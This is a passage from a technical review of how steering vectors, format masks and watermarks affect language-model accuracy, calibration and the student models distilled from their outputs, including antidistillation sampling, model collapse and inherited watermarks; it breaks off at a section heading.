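Their full formula lowers this further where the response is curved. They set ε to 0.001, which is strict because moving a choice between two equally likely tokens from 50% to 52.2% already reaches this limit. In the prime-number example, one unit of steering moves three logits by 1, 1 and 0.5, so a is √(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5 and the formula gives a maximum α of about 0.04. The exact limit is higher, about 0.07, because the formula assumes the worst case.

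In practice, the limit isn't guaranteed to hold at every token, because Azizi and colleagues estimate *a* as the median over 50 examples, and steering moves the logits further than that for about half of those examples. Small shifts also add up over a long trace. A divergence of 0.001 per token can total about 4 over 4,000 tokens, which is enough to make the steered traces very different from the originals.

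*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) applies the limit during generation by choosing the largest α from a fixed list that keeps the divergence below a threshold. This lowers α at sensitive positions, but it requires computing both the steered and the unsteered distributions.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, provide evidence that the measure is useful. When they altered different groups of neurons in a Llama 3 model, larger divergence on general text was associated with larger losses in ability. Their method scales individual neurons under a KL limit and writes the changes into the weights, so it isn't strictly a sampling-time intervention. When they used it to make a Llama 3 model safer, the model's average score on MMLU and two other benchmarks fell by 3.6 points. A simpler version, which chose neurons without regard to divergence, achieved similar safety but lowered the average by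 8.6 points.

A KL limit doesn't measure accuracy, because moving 2% of the probability from "big" to "large" can add as much divergence as moving it from a right number to a wrong one. The divergence also depends on the reference text, so a small shift on encyclopedia articles doesn't rule out a large one on maths problems.

### When steering helps reasoning

Azizi and colleagues used steering to shorten the traces of reasoning models, which often recheck results they have already established. They built the steering vector from 50 questions, each paired with a wordy solution from the model itself and a concise one from GPT-4o. The table compares ordinary and steered reasoning on GSM8K and the 500 problems of MATH500.

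| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, steered | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 3,984 | 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.6% | 88.6% | 1,080 | 536 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 3,554 | 2,353 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.3% | 2,610 | 850 |
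| QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 4,508 | 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.5% | 96.4% | 1,530 | 830 |

If a tenth of the answers change, a single comparison on 500 problems has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so one row can't rule out a small loss. Six rows with almost no change are good evidence against a large loss. The result also held when the vector was built from a different benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with a vector from GSM8K, and 88.4% on GSM8K with a vector from MATH500.

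Accuracy fell sharply at high enough steering strengths, and the strength given by the paper's formula was close to where the drop began. A prompt to write very short steps also worked well on the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 88.2% on MATH500 with 1,852 tokens.

Steering can also make reasoning more accurate. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All fish can fly; salmon are fish; so salmon can fly" is valid, though its conclusion is unbelievable. On a score that penalises being swayed by believability, Gemma-2-9B reached 98.3% in English with steering, 69.9% with a prompt to reason step by step, and 98.8% with fine-tuning.

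The same steering sharply reduced scores on tests of factual knowledge but often did less harm to scores on formal logic. This is plausible because the vector suppresses the meaning of the content, which factual questions depend on. An operator could therefore use such a vector only for logic problems.

### Choosing a strength

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down the largest acceptable loss and the tasks it applies to before running anything. Include at least one task with long answers, such as maths or code, because multiple-choice scores can miss the damage.
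2. Divide the data into three parts, for building the vector, selecting the settings and confirming them.
3. Choose the layer on the selection data. Then test a range of strengths that includes zero, and run the unsteered model twice to measure ordinary variation. The same runs can record the model's confidence, and their text can later serve to test what a student model picks up from it.
4. Discard every strength whose confidence interval for accuracy extends beyond the acceptable loss. Of the rest, take the weakest one that changes the behaviour enough. Raj took the one with the largest effect, which is useful for finding the limits of steering but adds risk if a smaller change would do.
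5. Compare the result with a prompt that asks for the same behaviour.
6. Fix the vector, layer, positions and strength, and test them once on the confirmation data. If they fail, leave the model unsteered or start again with new confirmation data. Trying the next strength on the same questions would turn the confirmation set into a second selection set.

The confirmation set has to be large enough that a harmless setting is likely to pass. If steering changes 10% of answers without lowering accuracy, about 690 questions give an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 3 points, using a one-sided 5% test. With three independent benchmarks of that size, the chance of passing all three is only 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,100 questions per benchmark.

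## Checking whether the model's probabilities can still be trusted

An altered model can pass every accuracy test and still give misleading confidence. Suppose a hospital's software sends a model's answer to a doctor for review whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. If steering raises the confidence without making the model more accurate, the doctor will review fewer of the wrong answers, although the model still gives as many as before.

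### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) names expected calibration error (ECE) as the most common measure. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

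ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points | 4 points |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 points | 4 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1 point |

The ECE is 9 points. Even when ECE is low, a model's confidence may not help identify wrong answers. A model that gave every answer 72% confidence and got 72 of the 100 right would have an ECE of zero, but its wrong answers would have the same confidence as its right ones.

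The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.1985, slightly better than the 0.2016 of a model that always gives 72%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) prefers measures of this kind because they need no bins and measure miscalibration separately from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.0085 of the 0.1985 score.

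Expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upwards in small tests. If a bin holds 10 answers with a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy differs from 70% by 11 points on average, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. With 100 answers, the average difference is about 4 points. A comparison should therefore use the same bins and the same number of questions with and without the intervention.

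### Three kinds of confidence

Evaluators can measure a model's confidence from the probability of the answer's tokens, recorded before or after the intervention. They can also generate several replies and count how many agree, so seven matching answers out of ten mean 70% confidence. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ greatly in calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68.4 points for token probabilities, compared with 14.9 for stated confidence. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) found that token probabilities were the better calibrated of the two on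 multiple-choice questions. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model that has written out a solution gives the next number a probability close to 1, whether or not the solution is right, whereas the multiple-choice models had to answer immediately with a letter.

The table shows what each intervention does to the three kinds of confidence if the preceding text stays the same.

| Intervention | Token probability, recorded afterwards | Agreement between samples | Stated confidence |
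|---|---|---|---|
| Format mask | Rescaled over the permitted tokens | Follows the rescaled probabilities | Limited to values the schema permits |
| Steering | Shifted by the vector | Follows the shifted probabilities | Can shift even if accuracy doesn't |
| KGW, one key | Higher for green tokens | Follows the boosted probabilities | May favour particular numbers |
| Gumbel-max, one key | 100% for the selected token | Complete | Same number every time |

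### Rescaling after a mask

Suppose a user asks whether a contract is valid. Without a mask, the model assigns a probability of 2% to "Yes", 1% to "No", and 97% to tokens that would begin an explanation. A mask that permits only "Yes" and "No" raises these to 67% and 33%. "Yes" was already twice as likely as "No", so the increase reflects no new information about the contract.

The 67% may still be accurate. If "Yes" is right in 65% of such cases, 67% is a much better estimate than 2%. The danger is that a program receives the 67% with no sign that the model gave most of its probability to other outputs.

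Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the total probability of the permitted tokens the feasible mass. They show that the divergence of the masked distribution from the original is ln(1/feasible mass). Here the feasible mass is 3%, so the divergence is 3.5.

In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an answer in JSON. With the mask on from the start, it answered 27 with a probability of 46%. When it could first write a draft without the mask, it gave the correct answer, 14, with a probability near 100%. This is a single example, and the accompanying experiments measured accuracy rather than calibration. The probability may also have been high only because the model was copying its draft, in which case a wrong draft would produce equally high confidence.

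Lower entropy after masking isn't evidence of better knowledge either. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that a mask consistently reduced entropy in a model that recommends online services. But in the contract example, masking would raise entropy from 0.15 to 0.64 if all of the removed 97% had been on one token, because it would replace a near-certain choice with a much less certain one.

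A limited search found no study that compared calibration with and without a format mask. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models but reported accuracy and valid formatting, not calibration. Nikas and colleagues rescaled probabilities over the letters A to D, as a mask would, and found their models overconfident. But they had no unmasked comparison, so it is unclear what effect the rescaling had.

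### Steering and token probabilities

Steering's effect on a probability is easiest to see in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 70% has log-odds of 0.85. If steering adds 1.5, the log-odds become 2.35, or a probability of 91%. If the steering vector adds this amount to the log-odds of whichever answer the model already prefers, the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. With accuracy at 70%, the model is now overconfident by 21 points.

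A steering vector that favours one particular answer can change which answer the model prefers. If the model gives "No" a probability of 70% and "Yes" 30%, adding 1.5 to the log-odds of "Yes" raises it to 66%. Such a vector makes the model overconfident in "Yes" and underconfident in "No", and the two errors can cancel out in an overall average.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report what looks like direct evidence that steering can harm calibration without reducing accuracy. They applied inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that steers a model towards truthful answers, to three 7-billion-parameter models. On the RACE reading test, Mistral's accuracy stayed at about 61.4%, but its ECE rose from 3.2 to 12.0 points. The table gives the ECE in points on two other tests.

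| Model | ARC, unsteered | ARC, ITI | HellaSwag, unsteered | HellaSwag, ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8.58 | 26.01 | 32.88 | 12.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.84 | 14.67 | 28.51 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.20 | 18.80 | 29.48 | 10.92 |

This experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on its figures. In all three models, the ITI values are 3.03 times the unsteered ones on ARC and 0.370 times on HellaSwag. The RACE figures for Mistral and DeepSeek also share a ratio. Separate measurements on different models would almost never agree so closely, so each benchmark provides at most one independent result.

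Nikas and colleagues tried to improve calibration by steering. They built vectors from 907 ambiguous sentences, each paired with a clear rewording, and added them to the activations of seven models. Calibration improved only in some cases. On AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have several readings, Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error, measured with a version of ECE without bins, fell from 54.3 to 45.8 points, but the overlap between its answers and the reference answers also fell, from 55.4% to 50.4%. The selected vector was twice as long as a typical activation in the layer where it was added, so some damage to the answers is unsurprising.

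They also recalibrated the steered and unsteered models on separate data, then compared them on a score that combines calibration with usefulness for decisions. Steering kept its advantage in only one of the seven models, so recalibration alone would have done as well for the other six.

### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar show that steering can greatly change a model's stated confidence without changing its ability. They asked models to estimate their chance of solving a problem before attempting it, and steered only that reply. The models then attempted the problems in a separate, unsteered run. Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on the maths problems was 45% without steering and ranged from 18% to 86% with it. When a model attempted the problem and rated itself in the same steered reply, stronger steering also reduced accuracy.

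No single steering strength can correct both an overconfident answer and an underconfident one, so Miao and Ungar also chose a strength for each question. A probe used the model's activations to estimate how likely the model was to answer correctly, and steering moved the model's stated confidence towards that estimate. ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5. The comparison doesn't include the probe's own estimate, which a program could report directly, so it is unclear what steering adds.

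Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, steered two 3-billion-parameter models away from overconfidence. Each model first answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. They applied steering only to the rating. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
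| 0 | 57.0 points | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 33.8 points | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 points | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 points | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 points | 0.163 |

Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE but worsened the Brier score, so a tester who looked only at ECE would have chosen 0.6. The stronger setting probably made the ratings more uniform, and so less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

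Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and fits an S-shaped curve that converts its confidence into observed accuracy. They fitted the curve on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than the best steering strength in all four comparisons, at 0.8 to 3.6 points against 2.0 to 10.3. Steering had an advantage in these comparisons, because they chose its best strength using the same data they used to report its results.

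In another test, the researchers replaced a model's wrong answer with either the right answer or a different wrong one before the model rated its confidence. They used only cases in which the right answer lowered an internal signal of confidence. On average, the right answer lowered the signal by 8.5 units and the different wrong answer lowered it by 7.7. In these cases, the signal depended more on whether the answer was the model's own than on whether it was right. A mask or watermark that produces an unusual answer might therefore lower the model's stated confidence even when the answer is correct.

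The effect of steering on stated confidence also depends on where the vector is added. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that steering at a position just after the answer strongly changed the stated confidence, while steering at the first token of the answer had no effect. Steering a whole reply for another purpose will also affect that sensitive position. For example, Ong and colleagues found that steering a model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but they didn't check whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

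In one reply from Nikas and colleagues' experiments, steering towards ambiguity lowered a model's confidence in the current Dalai Lama's birth year from 5 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. The answer was still right, but the model's explanation for the lower confidence relied on an invented successor born in 1965.

Steering can also change which questions a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. If the extra answers are to harder questions, accuracy among answered questions will fall even though the model's ability to answer them hasn't changed. A tester should therefore score the same questions in both conditions and report the share declined in each.

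### Watermarks and repeated samples

Suppose a calibrated model assigns 70% to answer A and 30% to answer B. If only B is on the green list, KGW with δ = 2 raises B to 76%. Software that records probabilities before the boost still reports 30%. B will appear more often than that under this key, but 30% is still the right confidence that B is correct, because the hash doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The boosted probability overstates that confidence by 46 points.

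The 30% is reliable only if the text before the answer is sound, because the model calculates its probabilities from that text, and the watermark may already have altered the reasoning in it. Rieff and colleagues found more confident reasoning from false premises when watermarks were strong, so the probabilities recorded before the boost may be too high as well.

The same δ can distort one model more than another. Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, point out that the effect depends on how much probability the model already gives to the favoured tokens. With δ = 2, a total probability of 1% on those tokens rises to 7%, and one of 50% rises to 88%. A test on one model is therefore weak evidence of the distortion in another, even at identical settings.

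Agreement between samples fails in a different way, because Gumbel-max picks the same answer every time when the key and context are the same. The model in the example would then show 100% agreement on its answer, whether it is A, which is right 70% of the time, or B, which is right 30% of the time. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) describes limited variety as a weakness of an earlier distortion-free scheme and proposes one that allows many more distinct replies.

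A standard correction for sampling error also fails when the repeated answers are identical. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence with a model's accuracy on each question, estimated from k repeated answers. Random error in that estimate inflates the Brier score by μ(1 − μ)/k, where μ is the true accuracy. To correct for this, the paper subtracts m(1 − m)/(k − 1), where m is the measured accuracy. If the true accuracy is 70%, the inflation is 0.021 with ten independent answers. With ten identical answers it is 0.21, but the correction subtracts nothing because m is either 0 or 1.

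A model writes its stated confidence in tokens, so a watermark can influence the number. If every reply puts the number after the same words, such as "My confidence is", KGW with a fixed key may favour the same digits each time, much as it favoured "Yes" or "No" after "Answer:". Software can avoid this by averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities before the watermark is applied. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) used such an average on unwatermarked models. The average was 0.9 points more likely than the number the model wrote to score a right answer above a wrong one.

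As with masks, a limited search found no direct measurement of calibration or uncertainty estimates on watermarked text. The nearest evidence, on refusals, comes from Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025). *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* found that watermarks made some models more helpful but less safe and others too ready to refuse. The arithmetic above shows how a watermark can distort confidence, but not how large the effect is in practice.

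### Recording and recalibrating confidence

One pass through the model gives the probabilities both before and after masking or watermarking, so recording both takes almost no extra compute. Steering changes the calculation that produces the probabilities, so the tester has to run the unsteered model over the same text to get the original ones.

When decoding uses a mask, the software should also record how much probability the mask removes at each step. A large amount at an opening brace may mean only that the model would have started with ordinary text. A large amount in the answer field is more worrying, and the program could then let the model explain itself or pass the question to a person. The threshold for doing so has to be based on data about how often such answers are wrong.

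Estimating confidence from agreement between samples requires a different watermark key for each sample. An operator who can't change keys could generate the samples without a watermark and watermark only the reply sent to the user.

The last step is to recalibrate on questions with known answers. Platt scaling replaces the log-odds L of the reported confidence with aL + b, with a and b fitted to the observed results. If steering has added 1.5 to the log-odds of every preferred answer, a = 1 and b = −1.5 turn the 91% back into 70%. If the vector favours "Yes", then "Yes" and "No" need separate corrections. But recalibration can't restore lost information. If the samples agree on every question, the reported confidence is always 100%, and recalibration can only replace it with the average accuracy.

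The calibration data must come from the deployed combination of model, prompt, temperature, schema, steering vector and watermark, and the check must be repeated if any of these changes. It must also use questions that were not used in the fitting. If the model's accuracy is 70%, about 660 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between its average confidence and its accuracy.

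## Judging what a student model learns from altered outputs

An operator can switch off a watermark, mask or steering vector, but a developer may already have trained a student model on the text it altered. To find out whether the alteration harmed the student, a tester trains one student on altered text and another on unaltered text from the same teacher, then gives both the same test with no watermark, mask or steering vector applied.

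### Why the student might suffer, and why it might not

Training makes the student more likely to produce each of the teacher's tokens, given the text before it. With enough data, the student's probabilities approach the distribution that produced the text, including any distortion. In the earlier example, the green-list watermark KGW with δ = 2 raised the average chance of a rare wrong token from 0.1% to 0.24%. A student trained on that text would tend to learn the higher error rate.

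A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's word probabilities on average over keys, but it can still skew what a student learns when contexts repeat. Suppose the same three-token context appears in 1,000 training examples, and the model is equally likely to follow it with "So" or "Thus". Ordinary sampling produces each word about 500 times. Gumbel-max with one key produces the same word all 1,000 times, so the student learns to use that word almost always after that context. This hardly matters for "So" and "Thus", but it would if one of the options were a mistake.

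Most of a watermark's effects on a student model should cancel out. Each training token moves the student's ability at a task slightly up or down. If a watermark changes a million of these movements at random, the changes add up to only about 1,000 times a typical change, because the sum of random changes grows with the square root of their number. If the changes all pointed the same way, they would add up to a million times a typical change.

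Developers also filter the teacher's text, usually by discarding traces with a wrong final answer. This removes many errors but keeps traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Rieff and colleagues found that a strong watermark more than doubled the rate of such traces in Phi-4, and a student trained on them could copy the flaws.

### TextSeal's distillation experiment

Sander and colleagues trained student models on text that the same teacher generated under each of three watermarks and without a watermark. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, attempted 5,000 maths problems that the student, the base model Qwen2.5-3B, had failed to solve. The researchers kept a trace only if it finished its reasoning, gave a final answer that matched the reference, and didn't repeat any 100-character passage three or more times.

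They tested the students on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, where the base model scored 64.5%. They then repeated the training twice, once with 1,991 traces per student and once with about 15.1 million characters per student. The last three columns give GSM8K accuracy.

| Teacher's watermark | Traces kept | All kept traces | Equal number of traces | Equal amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
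| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

Students trained on all the kept traces scored 10.7 to 15.4 points above the base model. Watermarked students did worse than the control in only two of nine comparisons, by at most 1.1 points. Sander and colleagues conclude that the watermarks made no significant difference.

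The experiment could have missed a moderate loss. With 1,319 questions, it had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 4.6 points between two students, if we treat their scores as independent. Random variation in training makes the detectable loss larger. The Gumbel-max student's score varied by 1.1 points across the three versions, even though it had the same 1,991 traces in each. The control's score varied by 3.3 points and was lowest when it had the most data.

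Across the four rows, the typical standard deviation is about 1.5 points. With that much variation, a single comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 6 points, but only a 15% chance of detecting a loss of 2 points. Detecting a 2-point loss reliably would take about nine students per condition. These estimates are rough because each row has only three related scores. The results are still strong evidence that students can gain a lot from watermarked traces, but all three watermarks were distortion-free, so they tell us little about KGW or the distortionary setting of SynthID-Text.

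Gumbel-max did clearly reduce the number of usable traces. Only 39.8% of its traces passed the filter, compared with 48.0% without a watermark, a gap of about eight standard errors. Sander and colleagues attribute this to repetition loops. A developer would have to generate about 21% more traces to keep the same number. The filter removed damaged traces and left a smaller training set, so a tester should report the share of traces kept as well as the student's accuracy. Training another pair of students on unfiltered traces would show how much harm the filter prevented.

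In a larger follow-up, *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 100 students, each with a different key, for each of three versions of TextSeal. On GSM8K and MATH-500, students trained on watermarked traces matched, on average, a student trained on unmarked traces, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one lucky key.

That comparison had only one unmarked student, so its error is still about 1.5 points if scores vary as much as in the first experiment. Chang and colleagues also trained 50 students on unmarked traces to test their watermark detector. Comparing the accuracy of those 50 with that of the 100 would cut the error to about 0.3 points without training new models.

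### When the alteration is meant to spoil the student

Antidistillation sampling alters a teacher's text on purpose so that competitors can't use it to train a good student. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, look for tokens that the teacher finds likely but that would make a student worse at a chosen task. The teacher's owner doesn't know which student a competitor will train, so a small proxy model takes its place. The teacher samples from

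q(x) ∝ exp(ln p(x)/T + λΔ(x)),

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x at temperature 1, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength. Δ(x) measures how much the proxy's loss on the task, a measure of its error, would rise after one small training step on x. The formula resembles KGW's, but the boost goes to harmful tokens instead of random ones.

Calculating Δ directly would require a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut:

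1. Before generation, they find the change in the proxy's weights that would increase its loss fastest. They save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly in that direction.
2. At each position, both copies calculate their next-token probabilities.
3. Δ(x) is approximately (ln p₂(x) − ln p₁(x))/ε, where p₁ comes from the original proxy, p₂ from the worsened copy, and ε is the size of the move.

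A token gets a boost if the worsened copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. This works because, for small steps, training on x changes the loss in proportion to how much the worsening step changes ln p(x).

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. At a setting where the teacher still scored 70%, the student was less accurate than before distillation. Raising the temperature enough to harm the student as much cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports the trade-off on GSM8K as a fall of about 40% in student accuracy for a 20% fall in teacher accuracy.

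The teacher's accuracy overstates how useful its text remained. In one trace from a setting where it scored 70.8%, the teacher repeated the word "fiber", declined to help with sales calculations and then solved the problem correctly. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, also found correct answers after incoherent reasoning, some of which mixed languages.

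The contrast with TextSeal therefore involves more than the difference between harmful and random changes. Libon and colleagues note that tests of such defences have usually trained students on unfiltered text, whereas Sander and colleagues removed wrong and repetitive traces. Savani and colleagues controlled for the direction of the changes by shuffling the Δ values among the tokens and flipping signs at random. They call this control a strong baseline, so random changes of that size may also do considerable harm. It is the closest of these experiments to a very strong distortionary watermark.

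Later methods try to spare the teacher:

- Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, have a second model rewrite each finished trace. They report that this lowered student accuracy by up to 61.3% while maintaining or improving the teacher's.
- Dao and colleagues train a small add-on to the teacher, which avoids running a proxy during generation.
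- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace.

A drop in a student model's performance measured right after distillation may not last. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that students trained on mildly altered text nearly caught up after further training, but those trained on heavily altered text still did worse.

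### Students of masked and steered teachers

A mask removes the same tokens every time, and a steering vector usually pushes in the same direction throughout, so their effects on a student model are less likely to cancel out than a watermark's.

In the earlier example of a format mask, 90% of masked replies began with A, compared with 9% of valid replies generated without it. A student trained on the masked replies would learn to start with A even when no mask was present. Generating replies without the mask until one is valid would give the student better examples. A schema with no field for reasoning also gives the student no reasoning to learn from. These predictions are based on how masks work, since none of the experiments above trained a student on masked replies.

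*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that training students on lists of numbers from steered teachers shifted the students' activations in the direction of the teacher's steering vector, even when that vector was random. This shift doesn't show whether the students became worse at maths or code.

*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses steering to produce a better teacher. It builds a steering vector by comparing correct solutions under a length limit with all other attempts, then trains the model to match a steered copy of itself. The student writes the text and the steered copy predicts each next token, so the method differs from training on text that a steered model wrote.

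Training a student model on the reasoning traces that Azizi and colleagues shortened by steering would be a good direct test of what a student learns from altered outputs. The student might learn to work efficiently, or it might never learn to check its steps.

Sander, Chang and their colleagues tested students trained on watermarked text only on maths. Their tests didn't cover whether such text harms students' coding or affects their calibration, or what happens when the teacher combines a watermark with a mask or steering. The GSM8K test also collected only one answer per question, so it couldn't show whether a student's repeated attempts had become less varied.

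### Loss of variety over repeated training

Small losses of variety can grow when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 2,000 texts, and each new model trains on 2,000 texts from the previous one. The phrase has a 37% chance of being missing from the first set, and the next model may then never produce it. If each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set, about 63% of such phrases will be gone after three generations, and some of the remaining ones will have become more common.

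Researchers call this process model collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the end point as a repetitive model that produces only high-probability text. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), collapse cuts off rare outputs instead of shrinking all outputs evenly, and it degrades code models too. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites evidence that keeping enough human text in the training data can prevent or soften collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changed the training procedure to ignore tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, and its models tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic text before collapsing.

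All of this can happen with ordinary sampling, so a test of watermarking needs an unwatermarked chain of models for comparison. The closest evidence on what a watermark might add comes from Liu and Han's *Break Step* (2026). In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of a small model on 2,100 texts written by the previous version. Their software chose tokens much as Gumbel-max does, but it derived its random numbers from a seed and the position in the text instead of a key and the preceding words.

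The experiment varied whether all texts shared the same random numbers and whether each generation reused those numbers. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were distinct after three generations. This share started at 98% or more in every case.

| Random numbers | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts, same every generation | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Shared by all texts, new every generation | 95.5% | 98.1% |
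| Different for each text, same every generation | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Different for each text, new every generation | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Variety collapsed within three generations only when all texts shared the same random numbers and each generation reused them. Sharing the numbers put the same phrases into many texts, training on those texts made the phrases more likely, and reusing the numbers made them more likely still. Training also left a bias towards repetition in the model's weights. When Liu and Han went back to giving each text its own random numbers, the share of distinct sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's output recovered to 82%, but one phrase still opened 46% of the texts.

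A watermark with a fixed key partly meets both conditions. The same key is used in every generation, but two texts share random numbers only where the few preceding tokens match. Any loss should therefore be slower than in the first row and strongest in common contexts, such as the openings of replies to the same prompt. Liu and Han compare a shared seed to a watermark but don't test one. The collapse they observed disappeared at a temperature of 0.7, and most of their results come from a single chain of models.

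A direct test would run three chains: one with a fixed watermark key, one with a new key in each generation and one with no watermark. It should measure accuracy as well as variety, because three of Liu and Han's eight models became incoherent even with independent random numbers, although nearly all the four-word sequences in their text remained distinct. Until someone runs this test, developers who train on their own models' output can avoid the risk by generating the training text without a watermark.

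## Testing a student model for an inherited watermark

Outsiders usually don't know which text a student model was trained on, so they can't compare students trained on altered and unaltered text. But if some of the text was watermarked, the student can learn the watermark, an effect researchers call radioactivity, and whoever holds the key can test the student for it.

### How a student learns the key's preferences

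Suppose a teacher is equally likely to follow "it is" with "clear" or "obvious". The green-list watermark KGW hashes the two preceding tokens, and under the teacher's key only "clear" is green after "it is". A boost of δ = 2 then raises the probability of "clear" to 88%. A student trained on enough watermarked examples of this context becomes more likely to write "clear" than "obvious" there, even with ordinary sampling and no key.

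The preference applies only after "it is". After any other pair of tokens, the hash gives an unrelated green list, so the student has to learn the preference for each context separately. An inherited watermark is therefore a large collection of small preferences, strongest in the contexts that appeared most often in the training text. Distortion-free watermarks also leave a trace, because the student usually trains on text from only one key.

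In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately taught student models a watermark. They used Llama 2 7B to generate 640,000 watermarked texts of 256 tokens each, then trained a second copy on them. That copy generated 200-token passages without any watermarking software. The table gives the median p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high.

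| Watermark | Tokens hashed | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, δ = 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| KGW, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

The student's watermark weakens quickly as the hash covers more tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 one-token contexts but about a billion two-token ones, so most of the longer contexts occur too rarely for the student to learn from them. More training makes the watermark easier to detect. In a version of the experiment where the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, five times as much training cut the p-value for KGW with two hashed tokens from 0.1 to 0.012.

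The published version of SynthID-Text hashes four tokens. If Google and Anthropic kept that setting, student models trained on text from Gemini or Claude should inherit only a weak trace of the watermark.

### Scoring the student's predictions

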